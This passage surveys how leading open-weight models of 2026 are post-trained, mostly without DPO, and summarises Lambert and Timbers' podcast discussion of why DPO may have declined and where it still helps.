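Most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 are trained without DPO. In Lambert and Timbers' survey, the recipes for DeepSeek V4, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra consist of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. In several of these, developers train a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, then train a general model to match the relevant specialist's probabilities for each token of the general model's own responses. NVIDIA lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with no preference stage. Microsoft AI (2026)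 included helpfulness and safety training in the reinforcement learning of MAI-Thinking-1. Such recipes can still use preferences as rewards for the model's own responses.

In the Interconnects podcast episode *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert suggests that DPO may have declined because laboratories that make more of their data with their own models have less need for it. OLMo 3's fine-tuning data came largely from other companies' models, and he thinks DPO helps correct the minor flaws this leaves. Timbers suspects that fashion also plays a part, and points out that NVIDIA saw large gains from a traditional preference stage in Nemotron 3 Super. Lambert and Timbers both worked on OLMo 3, so they know its recipe well but may also be inclined to defend it. Lambert still expects DPO to be an efficient choice for teams building a recipe from scratch.
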